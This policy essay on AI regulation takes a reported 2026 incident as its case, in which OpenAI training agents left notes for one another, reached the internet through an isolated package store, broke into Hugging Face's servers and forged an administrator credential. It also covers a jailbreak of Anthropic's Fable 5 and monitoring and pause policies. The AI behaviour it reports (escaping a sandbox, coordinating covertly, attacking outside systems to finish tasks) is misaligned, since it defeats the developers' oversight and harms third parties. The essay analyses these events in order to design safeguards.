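OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes two months of warning signs before the break-in. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI's isolated test machines could reach. On 26 May, an agent used Artifactory to get onto the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

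On 11 July, agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, eventually reaching 41 of them. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, and OpenAI was testing it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. So whether a capability-tier rule would have helped depends on which duties it imposed and whether they covered unreleased models.

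| Duty | Would it have applied to the main model? | When it could first have made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Test and report before release | No, because OpenAI did not intend to release the model | Never |
| Safeguards during development for Critical models | Probably not, because OpenAI rated no model Critical until September | Never |
| Secure isolation when training or testing High models | Probably, if the law covered unreleased models | Before the first note on 12 May |
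| Report unauthorised internet access within 72 hours | Yes, on the same condition, if staff recognised what had happened | 29 May |
| Stop after unauthorised access until someone finds the cause | Yes, on the same conditions | 26 May |

The duty to stop seems more useful than the isolation duty, even though the isolation duty looks best as written. OpenAI already had controls that were supposed to isolate its agents, and an inspector would have had to try to break out of the test environment to learn that they didn't work. The duty to stop requires only that someone notice a breach. OpenAI's staff did notice one but failed to see what it meant, and under a fixed rule an on-call engineer would not have had to make that judgement.

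California's SB 53 was already in force in July, but it mainly requires developers to follow their own frameworks. In OpenAI's framework, the wider development safeguards applied only to Critical models.

A law that only required more testing could have made matters worse. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents stuck on them kept looking for other ways to get the answer, including breaking into outside companies. Few people drafting a rule in 2025 would have thought to require that agents have an acceptable way to give up.

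Rules that classify models one at a time can also miss dangers that pass from one model to another. On 19 July, according to Axios, another internal model from the same family as Astra found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create an administrator's credential. A duty on the developer to clean and secure its whole research network would have covered this, which gives some support to Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating companies.

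OpenAI says its later tests show that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but hadn't applied them to its own evaluations, and a simple rule can close that kind of gap. But outsiders have checked only part of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June.

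Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing. A duty to test before release would not have prevented those breaches either, because they happened during the tests.

### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI acted faster than any rulemaking could have. As soon as it understood the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

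The monitoring policy that followed is close to a capability-tier duty. It covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A legislature could copy most of this into a statute, including the time limit.

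A tier rule might have brought the pause forward from July to May. It could also have required someone outside the company to agree before work resumed, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when its environments were safe enough. The monitoring will be a continuing expense, and a competitor that doesn't pay for it can train more cheaply. Under similar pressure, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so OpenAI's policy may not last unless the law makes its competitors follow the same policy.

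### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) repeats reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review models before release, and that the White House shelved it after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Those reports are hard to reconcile with Lennett's account, so they may concern an older version.

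The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies until 1 August to create a capability tier. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other trusted partners.

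The label imposes no duty, so it is likely to give false reassurance. The section that creates the tier expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed the threshold. The order was quick to issue and is fairly safe from legal challenge, since it compels no developer to do anything. Any later president could revoke it in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order.

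The framework would probably not have helped in July. It was not due until three weeks after agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and it concerns models being prepared for release.

### The June restriction on Anthropic's models

Ten days after signing the order, the administration took much stronger action. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a few trusted cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

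Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. For the government's side, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the method made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that eight other models, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in calling the flaw minor, but it named the eight models,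 so other researchers can check its claim more easily than Sacks's account.

The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a few countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

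Lawyers disagree about whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. Inside the United States, the rules apply when a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign national, and a chatbot user sees neither the code nor the weights. Rozenshtein considers the department's authority plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. That objection seems strong, and Rozenshtein himself notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

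The restriction came very quickly. According to Anthropic, it led the company to train a filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days.

That speed burdened customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to search their tools, automated agents and suppliers for anything that might still send requests to the two models. Other developers learned little about what would trigger the next letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).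 He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. That threat may last longer than the restriction did, but a court could still remove it.

With a published tier, both sides would have had a specific question to answer, such as whether the bypass let hackers do anything they couldn't already do with other tools. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on that question, as well as on how many kinds of attack it allows and how easy it is to find and use. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon method would have scored low and the shutdown would have been unnecessary, but if Sacks is right, the government could have justified its order in public.

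### The September accord

In September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord needed no new legal authority because it binds nobody. It could influence a company that cares about its reputation with customers or the White House, but a company that decided an audit was too expensive could skip it.

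The accord also left room for legislation, but AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what a law should contain. In *The Congress that could decide AI*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours notes that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He sees signs that mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections might win that many.

### What three years of waiting taught

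Waiting has value only if it prevents mistakes, as the option-value argument assumes. The table compares five duties that a legislature might have adopted in 2023 or 2024 with what had happened by late 2026.

| Early duty | What happened later | How the duty would have aged |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for models above 10^26 operations and none below | Small reasoning models such as o1-mini matched or beat larger ones at some tasks | Badly, by missing capable models |
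| Stop training when a model scores 80% on a listed benchmark | Astra scored 100% on an exploit benchmark | Badly, because old tests stop distinguishing between new models |
| Prevent users from getting help with weapons or attacks | Agents also caused harm with no malicious user | Well, but it would have been incomplete |
| Protect the weights against theft | Models became more dangerous to lose | Well |
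| Report serious incidents | Several companies' models broke into outside systems | Well, if it covered internal testing |

The case for waiting is strongest for the benchmark rule, which could have needlessly halted the training of many models. The compute rule's errors would have done less harm, since missing a small model leaves the public no worse protected than having no rule, apart from the false reassurance. The other three rules would have done some good throughout the period.

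Waiting also helped with the choice of safeguards. OpenAI now uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and Anthropic sets its filters to block some harmless requests as a safety margin. A rule that prescribed the methods of 2023 might have kept companies spending money on weaker safeguards. This supports leaving the choice of methods open, but it doesn't justify omitting the duty to prevent the harm.

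Much of the learning came from accidents, and outsiders depended on what the companies chose to publish. If the companies had been required to report incidents, regulators would have learned the same lessons sooner.

Waiting also affects the conditions in which legislators write a law. Wiblin expects that, after a worse incident, the typical legislator involved will know less about AI and the public may welcome interference with AI companies for its own sake. He therefore wants people to draft good legislation now. California could act within a month of the Long Beach earthquake partly because it already had architects to check school plans. AI regulators would need similar preparation, which is a small burden compared with the harm of a bad emergency law.

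### Incident records that would test a proposed duty

Much of this disagreement would narrow if governments kept a detailed record of AI incidents. For each one, investigators would note when the first warning appeared, how the developer had classified the model, whether the developer planned to release it, and which safeguards were running. Anyone proposing a law could then use the record to show which incidents its duties would have covered, and on what date.

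A short public summary would not be enough. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need to be able to do: run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For deeper investigations, METR suggests retraining models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. State attorneys general have started to seek evidence about the July break-in, and Alabama's has sent OpenAI a subpoena. But lawsuits are a slow way to build a record that researchers can compare across companies.

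Investigators could also replay incidents with and without a proposed safeguard. OpenAI has done something similar by turning ExploitGym's hardest tasks into a trap, with surrounding systems that a model could attack instead of doing its work. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. An outside laboratory could repeat this test with stricter isolation, or with a rule that stops the run at the first unauthorised connection.

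The record would need to include ordinary runs as well as incidents, because a duty to stop work also has drawbacks when nothing is wrong. If a proposed duty would have prevented the July break-in by stopping work in May, but would also have halted hundreds of harmless runs, legislators would at least know the trade-off.
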